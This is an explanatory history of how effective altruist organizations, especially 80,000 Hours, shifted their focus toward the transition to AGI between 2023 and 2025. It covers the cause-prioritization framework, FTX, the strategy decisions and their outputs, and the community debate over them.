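# How effective altruist organizations turned toward the AGI transition, 2023 to 2025

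## Effective altruism and its organizations before the turn to AGI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a body of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with limited time and money. It took shape among scholars at Oxford University around 2010. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's main website, tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries now apply it. In a definition that Giving Compass reprints, the philosopher Will MacAskill, one of the founders, divides it into two projects: research into how to maximize the good with a given unit of resources, and the attempt to use the results to improve the world. He tentatively defines "the good" as wellbeing, counted impartially.

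Effective altruists use the term cause area for a broad problem to work on or fund, and they try to be cause-impartial, which means choosing among cause areas by how much good they can do in each. Global health, factory farming, pandemic prevention and AI safety became the usual choices. The case for each tends to rest on a comparison of what money buys. *Effective altruism in depth* cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that insecticide-treated bednets save a child's life for about $5,500, while governments of rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save a life. It also notes that US pet shelters receive around $5 billion a year and advocacy against factory farming receives $97 million, although about 1,400 times more animals pass through factory farms.

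### How effective altruists compare causes

Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, chose its causes by asking how many individuals an issue affects and how deeply, whether other funders give it little attention, and whether a funder has clear ways to make progress. The usual names for these criteria are scale, neglectedness and tractability (or solvability). 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the work of the movement's career-advice organization, turns them into arithmetic. The good that an extra dollar does is a product of scale, solvability and neglectedness, in that order:

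$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% more resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% more resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

The middle terms cancel. Neglectedness matters because people take the best opportunities first, so returns diminish as a field gets more money. An extra $1 million adds 1% to a field that spends $100 million a year, roughly the scale of work on factory farming, and almost nothing to one that spends $300 billion, roughly the scale of global health.

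Since problems differ so widely on each factor, 80,000 Hours scores them logarithmically, with two points for every tenfold difference, and adds the scores. The results depend heavily on how one converts one kind of benefit into another. On the rubric for scale, ending extreme poverty and cutting the risk of human extinction by 1% each earn 14 points. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that these conversions are judgement calls and very sensitive to how one values future people and animals. It judges scale by significance for future generations, an approach based on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

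In 2016, 80,000 Hours scored ten problems this way and ranked risks from AI first and developing-world health last. The gap was more than six points, meaning that 80,000 Hours had concluded AI was over a thousand times more promising than developing-world health, according to *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. Someone who gave future generations less weight could have ranked the problems quite differently, and 80,000 Hours offered readers a quiz in which they could change the assumptions.

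The top score reflected worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks about as well as skilled people, although the exact threshold varies by author. Forecasts of when AGI or something comparable will arrive are called timelines. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. AI safety is a wider term for technical and policy work to prevent serious harm from AI, especially from systems that escape human control. The most extreme dangers are existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's long-term potential. Alignment would not remove every danger, since a small elite could use perfectly obedient AI to concentrate power.

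### The main organizations

Giving What We Can, founded in 2009, asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Its *What is effective altruism?* presents EA first of all as the question of how to do the most good with limited resources.

80,000 Hours is named after the approximate number of working hours in a career. In 2022 it had about 24 staff and contractors and spent $6.7 million. That year it held 1,423 advising calls, listed 4,317 vacancies on its job board and released 33 podcast interviews. It is also the most common route into the movement. In the 2024 EA Survey, 59% of respondents said it was important in getting them involved, so a change in what it promotes affects who joins.

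MacAskill, Toby Ord, Nick Beckstead and Michelle Hutchinson launched the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in February 2012. It supports the EA movement by running the EA Global conferences, funding and advising hundreds of local groups, moderating the online EA Forum, helping with interpersonal problems in the community and explaining EA to outsiders. Zach Robinson, who became its chief executive in 2024, describes its approach as "principles-first", meaning it promotes EA's way of reasoning above any one cause area. He also acknowledges that most of its money came from a single Open Philanthropy team, which works mainly on risks from emerging technologies.

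Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). It made more than $650 million in grants in 2022, according to Alexander Berger in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. On 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving to reflect its work for several major donors (Coefficient Giving 2025). By then it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014, according to its press release.

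These organizations were already concerned with AI before 2023. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, its 2025 announcement that it was narrowing its work to AGI, 80,000 Hours notes that it had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, though the effort it devoted to AI had varied. Organizations later came to work on AI more exclusively.

In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that EA's leaders planned from the start to recruit people with global poverty and then lead them toward existential risk. She quotes forum posts from 2011 onward, including a 2012 post in which MacAskill wrote that existential risk dwarfs poverty relief if one takes the arguments seriously. The posts show that influential people held this view early and that some of them advised keeping quiet about it in public. They are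 weaker evidence of a common plan, because most of them come from open forums, 80,000 Hours published its ranking, and a 2019 guide for EA organizers, which Weiss-Blatt also quotes, recommended mentioning a wide range of causes so that newcomers would not feel misled.

### FTX and the arrival of chatbots

For most of 2022, effective altruists were optimistic about their movement's growth. *The 3rd wave of EA is coming*, a forum post from before the crash, suggested that the movement was beginning to mature. That November, its author added that funding now looked "markedly weaker".

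The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's largest donors and the best-known example of someone "earning to give", or taking a highly paid job to donate the income. The team at his Future Fund, which made grants to long-term causes, resigned within days. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven charges in November 2023 over the theft of about $10 billion from customers and investors, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024.

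EA lost a major donor and came to depend more heavily on its main funder, Open Philanthropy. Berger (2024) reported that Open Philanthropy had nearly doubled its annual giving over two years, to more than $750 million.

The disruption to leadership lasted longer. 80,000 Hours was part of a the charity Effective Ventures. After the crash, the charity's UK arm made Howie Lempel, the chief executive of 80,000 Hours, its interim head, and Brenton Mayer stood in for him at 80,000 Hours. Lempel decided in October 2023 not to return, and Niel Bowerman took over in January 2024. 80,000 Hours said the long interim made ambitious plans difficult. The organization left Effective Ventures on 1 April 2025.

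It is unclear how much EA's reputation suffered. In 2023, eight people from leading EA organizations rated the damage to the brand at 4.5 on average, on a scale where 5 meant moderate and 10 catastrophic. Forum users disagreed about the damage among outsiders, and one cited his own research, which found little effect on public opinion. But several users described a collapse of confidence inside the movement. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, report that engagement with CEA's programs declined moderately for two years before recovering in 2025. MacAskill, in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), complains of a lingering "PR mentality", in which people asked what was good for EA's brand before asking what was true.

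OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. GPT-4 followed in March 2023. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful systems. Later that year, according to 80,000 Hours, hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Governments began to hire AI safety staff. By 2025, MacAskill was describing AI safety as a field with its own momentum and independent institutions.

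For anyone who reasoned with the three criteria, faster progress made AI safety work more urgent because the danger was nearer, but public attention weakened the case for it by making the field less neglected. That attention also meant people could now enter the field without going through EA.

### Early proposals for what EA should become

In July 2022, Claire Zabel wrote a memo that argued for changing how people are brought into work on existential risk. She then led grantmaking for longtermist community-building at Open Philanthropy, the main funder. She published the memo in *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel 2023) as her own hypothesis, not the funder's position. Many effective altruists had come to existential risk through moral philosophy, starting with a general wish to do the most good and then moving to arguments about the far future. Zabel argued that people no longer needed those premises,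 because anyone who believes that AI could kill everyone they know within decades has reason enough to act, whatever they think of future generations.

She imagined that she and her colleagues had woken without their memories and learned of the danger afresh. She thought they would be unlikely to recruit people through EA, because the route would look needlessly complicated and would put off capable people who found EA too utilitarian or abstract. She was also uneasy about the honesty of introducing newcomers to an open question while expecting them to reach a particular answer.

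Zabel acknowledged, against her own case, that a surprisingly large share of the people doing valuable work on existential risk had come through EA, and that in 2022 she knew of relatively few who had come through the existential-risk message alone. So she proposed a medium-sized shift of recruiting effort for a few years, while keeping the EA route strong. One reader raised the deeper objection that if EA had fixed its message on its favored cause in the early 2010s, it might have taken much longer to identify existential risk as a priority. Zabel's proposal is safest if the current ranking of causes is close to final, and she did think it unlikely that her colleagues would stop seeing transformative technology as a plausible near-term prospect.

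In March 2023 Berger invited Zabel, MacAskill, Bowerman and others to a working group on the same question. Its eight members were the people who rated the damage from FTX. *Update on cause area focus working group* reports their anonymous survey. On a scale from 0 (all outreach under the EA name) to 10 (all outreach for specific causes), with 5 as the existing balance, nearly everyone answered between 6 and 8. They agreed that CEA should turn one of its three annual conferences into an event on existential or AI risk, and CEA later tried a Bay Area conference on global catastrophic risks. Six of the eight also thought that much EA outreach understated its existential-risk motive in a problematic way, which gives Weiss-Blatt's complaint some support from the leadership. But the answers were quick guesses from a narrow group, and forum readers objected that it included nobody from an animal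 welfare organization.

Ben West, then at CEA, took a longer view in his 2023 post "Third wave EA". In his deliberately simplified scheme, a first wave from 2010 to 2017 was short of money, asked for donations and centered on global health. A second, from 2017 to 2023, was short of talent, asked students and young professionals to change careers and centered on longtermism. He was unsure whether a third had begun, but if it had, he would date it from the open letter of 22 March 2023. He sketched three futures as illustrations and not as forecasts:

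| Possible future | What happens | Scarcest resource | Flagship cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics and civil society | The public wants heavy regulation of AI, and EA turns to petitions and advocacy | Political will | AI regulation |
| Forefront of weirdness | AI safety goes mainstream and leaves EA, which moves on to stranger questions | Research | Digital sentience |
| Return to non-AI causes | AI safety goes mainstream and its advocates leave EA | Money | Animal welfare |

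In two of the three scenarios, AI safety separates from effective altruism. One commenter thought the scheme left out the loss of trust and prestige, and would have dated the new wave from about 10 November 2022, when the FTX fraud came to light. Another, writing from outside EA's main hubs, said that most people still first came to EA because of poverty and disease.

By autumn 2023, forum users were directly debating whether AI safety should separate from EA. MacAskill wrote in a comment that AI safety was now big enough to have its own movement, and that he feared it would "end up eating EA". He noted that global health and animal welfare had their own movements before EA existed, whereas AI safety had grown largely within EA. He wanted far more resources for AI safety, but he also wanted EA to survive as an open inquiry in case AI progress slowed, AI safety became crowded, or the argument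 for it proved wrong. One commenter replied that if people reach AI safety by applying EA's principles, pushing their work outside EA punishes them for doing so.

Tom Barnes (2023), in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, suggested in September that AI safety should grow within the machine-learning community while EA grew as a movement and in other causes. He called this rough speculation. The most telling response concerned people who work on global health. By one commenter's estimate, EA spent about $400 million on global health in 2021, against nearly $70 billion of development assistance for health worldwide, so those people had many alternatives to EA. If EA's conferences and forum came to feel mainly about AI, they could stop coming, and the two communities would separate without anyone deciding that they should.

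## 80,000 Hours: what it decided in 2025 and what changed

On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced on the EA Forum that it would put its "proactive effort" into the AGI transition, the period in which companies develop AGI and society changes because of it. For nine years it had ranked AI as the most pressing problem while still writing about many others, but it would now largely stop writing about those.

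### The reasoning

80,000 Hours started from the view that frontier AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It cited the resources flowing into AI development and the speed of recent progress. It called the outcome "far from guaranteed", gave no probability and left the full defense to a later article. It then argued that laws and norms for AGI were not yet in place, so people who joined the field soon could still shape them. Finally, it believed it could help more people do so in time.

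80,000 Hours concluded that most of the very best ways to have an impact with a career now involve helping the AGI transition go well. It did not tell everyone to work on AI, because personal circumstances and fit still matter.

Because returns diminish, an organization that ranks AI first could still do more good by spending the last tenth of its effort on another problem. 80,000 Hours thought it was far from the point where that would be true. It lacked the writers and researchers to cover AI safety well, and it wanted to do that first. This is a reason for one organization of about 40 people, and 80,000 Hours was cautious about applying it to others. It acknowledged that other areas would become more neglected, which by its own criteria makes it more valuable for someone else to work on them. It pointed to two other career services, Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good, and suggested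 that someone start a new one for biosecurity or nuclear security.

80,000 Hours expected some people to doubt its forecasts and others to prefer its old service covering many causes, whatever they thought about AI. Forum users soon raised both objections. 80,000 Hours called the decision a bet that might fail but was right given what it knew. One reader wanted the AI work to go to a sister organization with its own name. A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a second website and might still build one, but first had to decide what to do with its existing one, which did not convey the urgency staff felt. The staff member said that a narrower focus might lose some of the organization's usual audience, and with it some of its influence on AI, but that a broader one would miss new audiences and fail to tell readers what staff believed.

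The announcement came with four goals for 2025:

1. Form deeper views about the biggest risks from advanced AI and how to reduce them.
2. Explain to people why and how they can help.
3. Connect users with openings in the field, partly by expanding headhunting.
4. Build an internal culture of speed and automation.

The goals were for one year, but 80,000 Hours meant the direction to last and set a "reasonably high threshold" for changing it. It planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, such as news about the likely course of AI or about its own ability to have an impact. The announcement included no specific thresholds.

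### The forecast moves back

The announcement on 80,000 Hours' website now has AGI plausibly arriving "within the next decade", while the forum post has "by 2030". The two differ because 80,000 Hours later changed the wording on its website, not because it originally gave the public a milder forecast than it gave effective altruists. 80,000 Hours explains in a footnote that the page had the 2030 date through January 2026, and the December 2025 version does include it. It changed the date because it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, although it puts less than even odds on each period.

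In a strategy statement from May 2026, 80,000 Hours (2026) gives a later date again. It expects that "likely by 2040", and potentially much sooner, AI will be able to do the most economically valuable cognitive tasks. It chose a conservative date so that the document would not age quickly, and asks readers not to treat it as an up-to-date forecast.

The original argument needed only a fair chance that AGI would arrive soon and that people changing careers now could affect how it goes, so a delay of a few years weakens it only slightly. The delay does weaken the case for acting quickly. If AGI arrives in 2034, a student who starts a four-year course in 2026 can still finish in time to be useful, and slow projects such as a book have more time to make a difference. 80,000 Hours still targets people aged 18 to 45, partly because younger people are more willing to change careers, though it notes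 that older people can often contribute sooner.

The two versions also treat effective altruism differently. On the forum, 80,000 Hours said EA values were still important. On its website, it says the shift does not represent a change in values, which it describes as "deeply informed by the principles of effective altruism". The values are much the same in both: impartiality, truth-seeking, and scope sensitivity, which means caring more about a problem when it affects more individuals. The website's wording suits readers who have never heard of the movement. By May 2026, 80,000 Hours considered itself part of the EA ecosystem but intended to act on its own views and appeal to a much wider audience.

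### What stopped and what stayed

80,000 Hours told readers to assume that it would publish no new articles unrelated to the AGI transition for the foreseeable future. It would do little or no research into careers in other cause areas and less to build the EA community in general. It kept its old articles and podcast episodes online, though it might promote them less. It still listed roles outside AI on its job board, but set a higher bar for them. It also kept its career guide, because the text was nearly ready, a publisher had already signed for it, and 80,000 Hours thought that readers who learned to think about impact would be more useful in AI as well.

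Staff were to choose their other work by asking "How much does this work help make AI go better?" rather than how closely it related to AI. Under this test, an article on engineered pandemics could qualify if advanced AI would make them easier to cause. A podcast guest with nothing to say about AI might qualify by attracting a large audience. 80,000 Hours admitted that the test left many judgment calls, such as whether to keep updating its material on mirror biology, the study of organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Some scientists fear that these organisms could evade immune systems.

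80,000 Hours made the deepest cuts to work on other topics where it competed with AI work for staff time. Adding a global health vacancy to the job board takes little away from the search for AI vacancies, but a writer who spends a month on global health can't spend that month on AI. Advisors had already been giving priority to people interested in AI risk, so their work changed less than that of the podcast team, which had covered a variety of subjects.

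In November 2026, the 80,000 Hours website emphasized AI but still covered many causes. Its menu had a separate section for AI careers and a link explaining the focus on AI, and it placed nine AI-focused career paths above the rest. The menu also listed factory farming, global health and climate change as "core problems", alongside loss of control over AI, extreme concentration of power, engineered pandemics and great power conflict. 80,000 Hours was more explicit in its May 2026 strategy, where it gave its current focus as misaligned AI systems that seek power, extreme concentration of power and AI-enabled biological risks. It also described itself there as "cause-neutral", meaning that its activities would change if it stopped believing that advanced AI was the most pressing problem.

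### Staff, spending and audience

80,000 Hours was growing long before the announcement. The figures below come from its review of 2023 to mid-2025, in which it revised some numbers it had published earlier.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and contractors (full-time equivalent) | 24.1 | 34.0 | 36.8 |
| Spending | $6.7 million | $9.1 million | $10.4 million |
| Hours people spent with its content | 446,000 | 531,000 | 579,000 |
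| Website visits | 4.6 million | 6.0 million | 6.6 million |
| Podcast hours | 275,000 | 306,000 | 375,000 |
| Advising calls | 1,423 | 1,507 | 1,317 |
| Clicks on job-board vacancies | 432,000 | 781,000 | 962,000 |
| Candidate searches for employers | program paused | 98 | 129 |

From 2022 to 2024, spending at 80,000 Hours rose faster than the hours people spent with its content. In a comment on the forum version of the organization's review, Vasco Grilo divided spending by hours and got $14.9 an hour for 2022 and $18.0 for 2024. The measure is crude because the costs include advising and the job board, while the hours do not. By September 2025, people had already spent more than twice as many hours with the content that year as in all of 2024, mainly because of the organization's videos.

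In its *Half-year update* for the end of 2025, 80,000 Hours reported that it had reached 50 staff. Fifteen worked in operations, 12 in career services, seven on the podcast, six on the website, four on video, and three each in marketing and the chief executive's office. The count is not quite comparable with earlier ones, which included contractors and a share of the operations staff of Effective Ventures, its former parent charity. Some of the growth had little to do with AI, since 80,000 Hours had to run its own finance, hiring and governance once it was independent. In May 2026, Arden Koehler advertised eight more positions and described staff capacity as one of the organization's biggest bottlenecks.

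Staff felt that the change had gone well internally, with more energy and excitement. They had weekly talks on AI, discussion groups and access to the best AI tools. But 80,000 Hours warned that its review was "more positively framed" than it would otherwise have been, because it had kept the review short, challenges are harder to write about clearly, and the program updates mostly covered recent months that had gone relatively well. In September 2026, the newest entry in 80,000 Hours' *Organisational reviews* was still the update for the second half of 2025, so figures for 2026 come mainly from job advertisements, which are written to attract applicants.

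### The website and the podcast

After the announcement, the web team added a section on AI, including an article on the case for expecting AGI by 2030. It also published profiles of three problems other than AI systems that seek power: power grabs, in which a small group uses AI to take control; catastrophic misuse, such as using AI to develop weapons; and gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI takes over more of what they do. MacAskill later urged the whole movement to give such problems more attention.

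The website's audience had grown partly because 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships. Its newsletter list doubled from about 279,000 at the end of 2022 to 563,000 at the end of 2024. In spring 2025, its own analysis suggested that the advertisements were not attracting especially promising users as cheaply as it wanted, so it decided to cut marketing from about $3 million a year to $1 million. Website visits fell in the second half of 2025, but given the marketing cut, the fall is weak evidence about the effect of the new focus on AI.

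The podcast changed its subject and its format. The team began to favor video in late 2024, and by June 2025 YouTube accounted for 64% of the time people spent with the show, up from 20% in 2024. By then, people were listening and watching at a rate of about 560,000 hours a year, up from 375,000 in 2024. The team suspected that YouTube viewers might be less engaged than the rest of the audience.

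In *changes to the 80k podcast*, a post from late 2025, the 80,000 Hours team said it expected about 80% of episodes to be about AI for the foreseeable future. It reasoned that more officials and executives now had to make decisions about AI without a background in the technology. It also planned more episodes, more hosts and new formats. To justify the investment, it cited a 2023 Open Philanthropy survey about what had drawn people to work on global catastrophic risks. Of the people 80,000 Hours had significantly influenced, 45% said the podcast was an important part of that influence. Those people had listened to a show that covered a wider range of subjects, so the survey is weaker evidence for a show that is mostly about AI.

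Some longtime listeners disliked the change. One had recommended the podcast to dozens of people over the years, but to nobody since it turned to AI. Another thought it had become a niche show for people who already believed AI was very important, and so could not persuade decision-makers who didn't. A member of the podcast team replied that they had independently begun to worry that the show was too narrow and repetitive, and would take this into account in planning for 2026. They did not expect it to become as interesting to forum readers as it once was, because its strategy for having an impact had changed. By August 2026 the podcast had four hosts.

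### AI in Context

80,000 Hours had made videos before, but it set up a dedicated video program only in 2025, under Chana Messinger. The program's YouTube channel, AI in Context, launched on 9 July with Aric Floyd as host. Its first long video, a 34-minute film, dramatized *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which rapid AI progress leads either to human extinction or to an extreme concentration of power. The second, released in October, was about how Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, came to call itself "MechaHitler".

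Messinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, reported 8.9 million views for the first video. The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000. People watched it for about 1.4 million hours, and the average viewer saw 29% of it. The second video got 2.7 million views and about 419,000 hours of watch time, and the average viewer saw 35% of it. Including staff time, the first video cost roughly $160,000, or 11 cents per hour watched, and the second cost roughly $174,000, or 39 cents per hour.

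Messinger was much less sure what an hour of watching is worth. Video viewers are less likely than website readers to belong to the target audience, and they probably engage less deeply, but more of them would never have found 80,000 Hours otherwise. She thought an hour of video could reasonably be valued at between a three-hundredth and a third of an hour spent reading the website. The first video's 1.4 million hours would then be worth between 4,700 and 470,000 hours of reading. People spent about 157,000 hours reading the website in 2024, so the video would be worth between 3% and 300% of that year's reading.

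The pessimistic estimate treats an hour of viewing as worth a three-hundredth of an hour of reading. Even then, the equivalent of one hour of reading cost about $33 for the first video and $117 for the second, which Messinger considered at the low end of what 80,000 Hours pays in other programs it thinks worthwhile. But this comparison measures only attention. She had no good data on who was watching or whether they then did anything differently. The team wanted viewers to act but was unsure what to ask of them. When a commenter who works on animal charities asked what the videos were meant to achieve, Messinger agreed that the team had no final measure of success and did not know how much impact it was having, which she called its biggest open question.

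### Moving people into jobs

Placements are closer than views to what 80,000 Hours wants, but a hire doesn't show whether the job reduced any risk or whether the employer would otherwise have found someone nearly as good.

The headhunting program shows how shorter timelines changed the organization's choices even before 2025. Between 2018 and January 2021, staff drew up lists of candidates for employers. They then paused the work because the team was small and early data suggested that headhunting was less cost-effective than advising. They restarted it in 2023, when they knew more candidates and employers had more openings in AI safety, policy and security. Staff also thought transformative AI was more likely to come soon, which favored programs with quick results such as headhunting, since a search can fill a post within months while an advising call might change a career over several years.

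From 2023 to the review in September 2025, the team ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which the search had made some difference, or about one for every 20. For the 15 it counted in 2025, it applied a fairly strict test, requiring that the employer had not been considering the candidate and that the candidate had not applied by another route. Many of the searches were recent, so some hires may have come later.

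Automation accounts for much of the volume. A search used to take a person two to five hours. From late April 2025, a large language model drew up the list from a form the employer filled in, and a person checked it. The whole process could take as little as five minutes. The team completed 100 searches that spring quarter, against a previous record of 47, but did not know how the automated lists compared with human ones. By the end of the year it had turned back toward searches that people ran with AI assistance, because it thought a few excellent searches for top organizations were worth more than many good ones.

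In August 2026, Lucia De Santis reported in *80 000 hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting* that the team had run 187 searches for 79 organizations in the previous quarter and had helped to place more than 40 people since 2025. She did not say whether these placements met the strict test. The team's database held more than 16,000 candidates, but about half of the people employers eventually hired had never been in it. The main constraint was now the breadth and quality of the candidate data, whereas a year earlier the team had thought it was the number of suitable roles.

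The job board reaches far more people. It published 5,498 vacancies in 2024, and 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found a job or another opportunity through it that year. The organization thought the true number could be up to three times as high, because people report late or not at all. After the announcement, staff tagged the most important AI roles and reworked the list of recommended organizations around AGI. They spent less time on global health, climate change and animal welfare, where they relied more on outside evaluators and accepted that they might miss roles at less established groups.

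For the half-year update, 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organizations and learned of about 181 placements from its job board that it had not known about. Some of these hires may have been made earlier, so the count cannot show whether the board placed more people after the change in strategy. Among the 45 organizations with usable answers, the board supplied about a fifth of the top candidates. Employers' median satisfaction stayed at 8 out of 10, but they got more weak applicants from the board than in 2024. The board missed its target for clicks at the end of 2025 because the team was busy building a personalized portal for users.

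The advising team became more selective. Applications rose from 5,663 in 2022 to 9,444 in 2024 while the number of calls fell slightly, from one call for every four applications to one for every seven. In 2025 the team raised its bar again, which cut calls by about 20%, and began to approach talented people who might contribute to AI safety soon. Throughout, people rated the usefulness of their calls at about 6 out of 7, though these ratings don't measure what they did with the advice. 80,000 Hours also built a chatbot for people who didn't get a call, which was in testing at the end of 2025. By November 2026 the website offered a free AI career advisor to anyone.

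### The 2026 career guide

*80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*, the book the organization kept despite its cuts, came out in the United States on 26 May 2026 and in Britain two days later. It is Benjamin Todd's revision of the career guide he first wrote years earlier as a founder of the organization. Bella and 80000_Hours (2026) wrote in *80,000 Hours is coming to bookstores in May* that the guide had an outsized influence compared with the organization's other programs, but that surveys suggested over 95% of college graduates had never heard of 80,000 Hours. The self-published 2017 edition reached about 60,000 readers, and Penguin hoped the new one would reach about 200,000 within two years.

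They described the book as still "cause-agnostic" and said it discussed AI where it affected the reader's choices. Readers had often asked why the title was not "20,000 Hours", if AGI was only a few years away. They answered that short timelines were uncertain, that the name was well known, and that a person's career would still be their biggest opportunity to have an impact even if the next five to ten years were decisive. They thought a new book about careers in the age of AI might have been more popular but would have taken about four times as long.

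In Thing of Things' *Finding your passion and altruism*, Ozy Brennan called the new edition "significantly more AI-forward" and said its advice makes sense for people who expect transformative AI within a decade. Both descriptions fit the table of contents, in which most of the 15 chapters deal with ordinary questions, such as what makes a job satisfying, how to choose a problem and how to network. AI comes up in the answers, especially in the chapters on the most pressing problem and the most useful skills. In a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Todd argued that companies might automate AI research within a few years, and that almost anyone could help steer the transition, even without a technical background.

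Early reviews were favorable. Publishers Weekly's review of *80,000 Hours* called the book "deeply researched" and found its use of data convincing. The economics blog Marginal Revolution (2026) liked that it "runs the numbers in a serious way" in a field full of platitudes about following one's passion. Penguin's product page bills it as an instant *Sunday Times* bestseller, which points to strong early sales in Britain, but Penguin's target was for two years. The career changes that 80,000 Hours hopes for will take even longer to appear, and many of those it credits to earlier editions were in factory farming and global health as well as AI.

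## The dispute over the 80,000 Hours decision

Several people who objected to the decision were already convinced that AI mattered. One of them, the forum user zdgroff, worked on AI full time and was mostly persuaded of longtermism. Commenting on the announcement by 80,000 Hours (2025), he wrote that the ranking of causes was too uncertain for a central EA organization to commit entirely to one, especially an organization that attracts people through a general wish to do good. Other readers were relieved because they had feared that the larger EA organizations would react to AI too slowly.

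A few critics thought the change was too timid. Geoffrey Miller argued that 80,000 Hours, by speaking of "helping the transition to AGI go well", assumed there was a safe way to build AGI, and that it had already done harm by encouraging young effective altruists to join AI companies. Arden Koehler, who runs the website, replied that a pause would help if everyone kept to it, and that working out how to arrange one fell within the new focus. She was less pessimistic than Miller about AGI, but had less hope than he did that the world could be made to stop building it.

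### A separate brand for AI

Rocky, the reader who wanted a sister organization for the AI work, asked 80,000 Hours to keep at least a lean version of its old service under the old name. Over thirteen years, the service had built up search rankings, trust and name recognition that newer projects could not quickly reproduce.

Another commenter argued that at least one EA organization should give career advice across causes, and that 80,000 Hours should do it because it is the obvious candidate. A reply used the same reasoning for the opposite conclusion, arguing that at least one organization should give excellent advice on AI careers right now, and that 80,000 Hours should do it because only it can do so quickly. Anyone who accepts both arguments has to decide which gap in advice would do more harm over the next one to three years, and which one another organization could fill more easily.

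Koehler said staff were open to a second website but not a second organization, which would take too much work when they felt the change was urgent. She added that a cause-impartial organization should tell its audience which problems it thinks most pressing. That justifies putting AI at the top of the website, but not ceasing to write about everything else. The practical argument is better, and it depends on the forecast. An audience takes years to build, so a new AI brand would have been small in the years that 80,000 Hours thought might be decisive, though there was time to build one if AGI is 15 years away.

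Romain, who managed the French translation of the career guide, made the narrower request that 80,000 Hours change its work but keep its branding. He had found effective altruism while looking for career advice and was quite sure he would have skipped a website about AI. By 2024, AI was getting the biggest share of his donations. Staff replied that they planned to keep presenting 80,000 Hours as a source of general advice on impactful careers, and would test different wordings on users. But another commenter wanted the rebrand to be obvious, because people might otherwise assume that 80,000 Hours still covered global health careers and see no need for a new organization. The November 2026 website puts AI first but keeps the other causes in its menu, so it could give that impression.

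### Newcomers to other causes

In the 2024 EA Survey, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important for getting them involved in EA, little changed from 58.0% in *EA Survey 2022*. But the share who had first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours rose from 13.5% to 15.8%, and was about a quarter among the newest members. 80,000 Hours reported in its review that 34% also counted it among the largest influences on their ability to have an impact, second only to personal connections.

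These figures somewhat overstate the importance of 80,000 Hours, because some respondents learned of the survey through the organization. Excluding them lowers the 59% figure to 53%. The figures also describe the service before it changed, since *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (Rethink Priorities, 2024) gave 31 December 2024 as the planned closing date, well before the announcement. They can't show how many people would have become involved in effective altruism without 80,000 Hours.

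The change affected university groups immediately. An organizer at the University of Chicago said his group had always asked people finishing its introductory course to apply for a call with 80,000 Hours, but would now probably stop. The organizers had already grown uneasy about presenting the calls as useful for every cause while knowing that the advisors leaned toward AI. One commenter thought sending undecided students to 80,000 Hours would feel like "a bit of a bait and switch". Another thought the announcement had made things more honest, since students could now see where the advice was likely to lead.

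Staff did not deny that the decision would hurt recruitment into EA. Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, wrote that the organization's purpose was to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to bring people into EA. Nick Laing, one of the sharpest critics, replied that it brought in many people whatever its purpose. Chana Messinger, who had just joined to run the video program, called the effect on recruitment "definitely a hit" but thought it was worth taking. In a later comment, Koehler guessed that 80,000 Hours would contribute at least slightly less to EA's growth. She had already abandoned an update to its article on building the movement. But she expected 80,000 Hours to keep sending people to the forum and to EA conferences, and hoped that the new focus would attract older people and others whom the old message had not reached.

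Part of the dispute was whether anyone else could replace the old service. One commenter argued that the forum and university groups are close to natural monopolies and so owe something to people in every cause, whereas anyone with advisors and a funder can offer career advice. Conor Barnes, who runs the job board, described a rough division of labor in which 80,000 Hours covers existential risk, Probably Good covers global health, and Animal Advocacy Careers covers animal welfare. A reader who had been reluctant to recommend Probably Good looked at its website again and found it much improved. CEA's chief of staff wrote that there would be gaps for CEA to fill too, and called them "big shoes to fill".

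These were expectations voiced in the days after the announcement, and it remains unclear whether the organizations had filled the gap by late 2026. Barnes's division would still leave out the people the critics worried about most, those who want to do good but have not yet chosen a cause. Of the organizations named, Probably Good comes closest to serving them, but Laing called the alternatives "minnows" compared with 80,000 Hours.

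### Consultation and notice

A newcomer to the forum, who credited 80,000 Hours with their move from clinical medicine toward biosecurity, complained that the organization had neither consulted nor warned the community. With notice, Probably Good could have prepared for more users, and groups that had built their courses around 80,000 Hours articles could have looked for replacements. Other users were less troubled. One said the announcement only made official what had long been true. Another doubted that notice would have done much more than soften the shock, and saw organizations' freedom to act on their own judgment as a strength of the movement.

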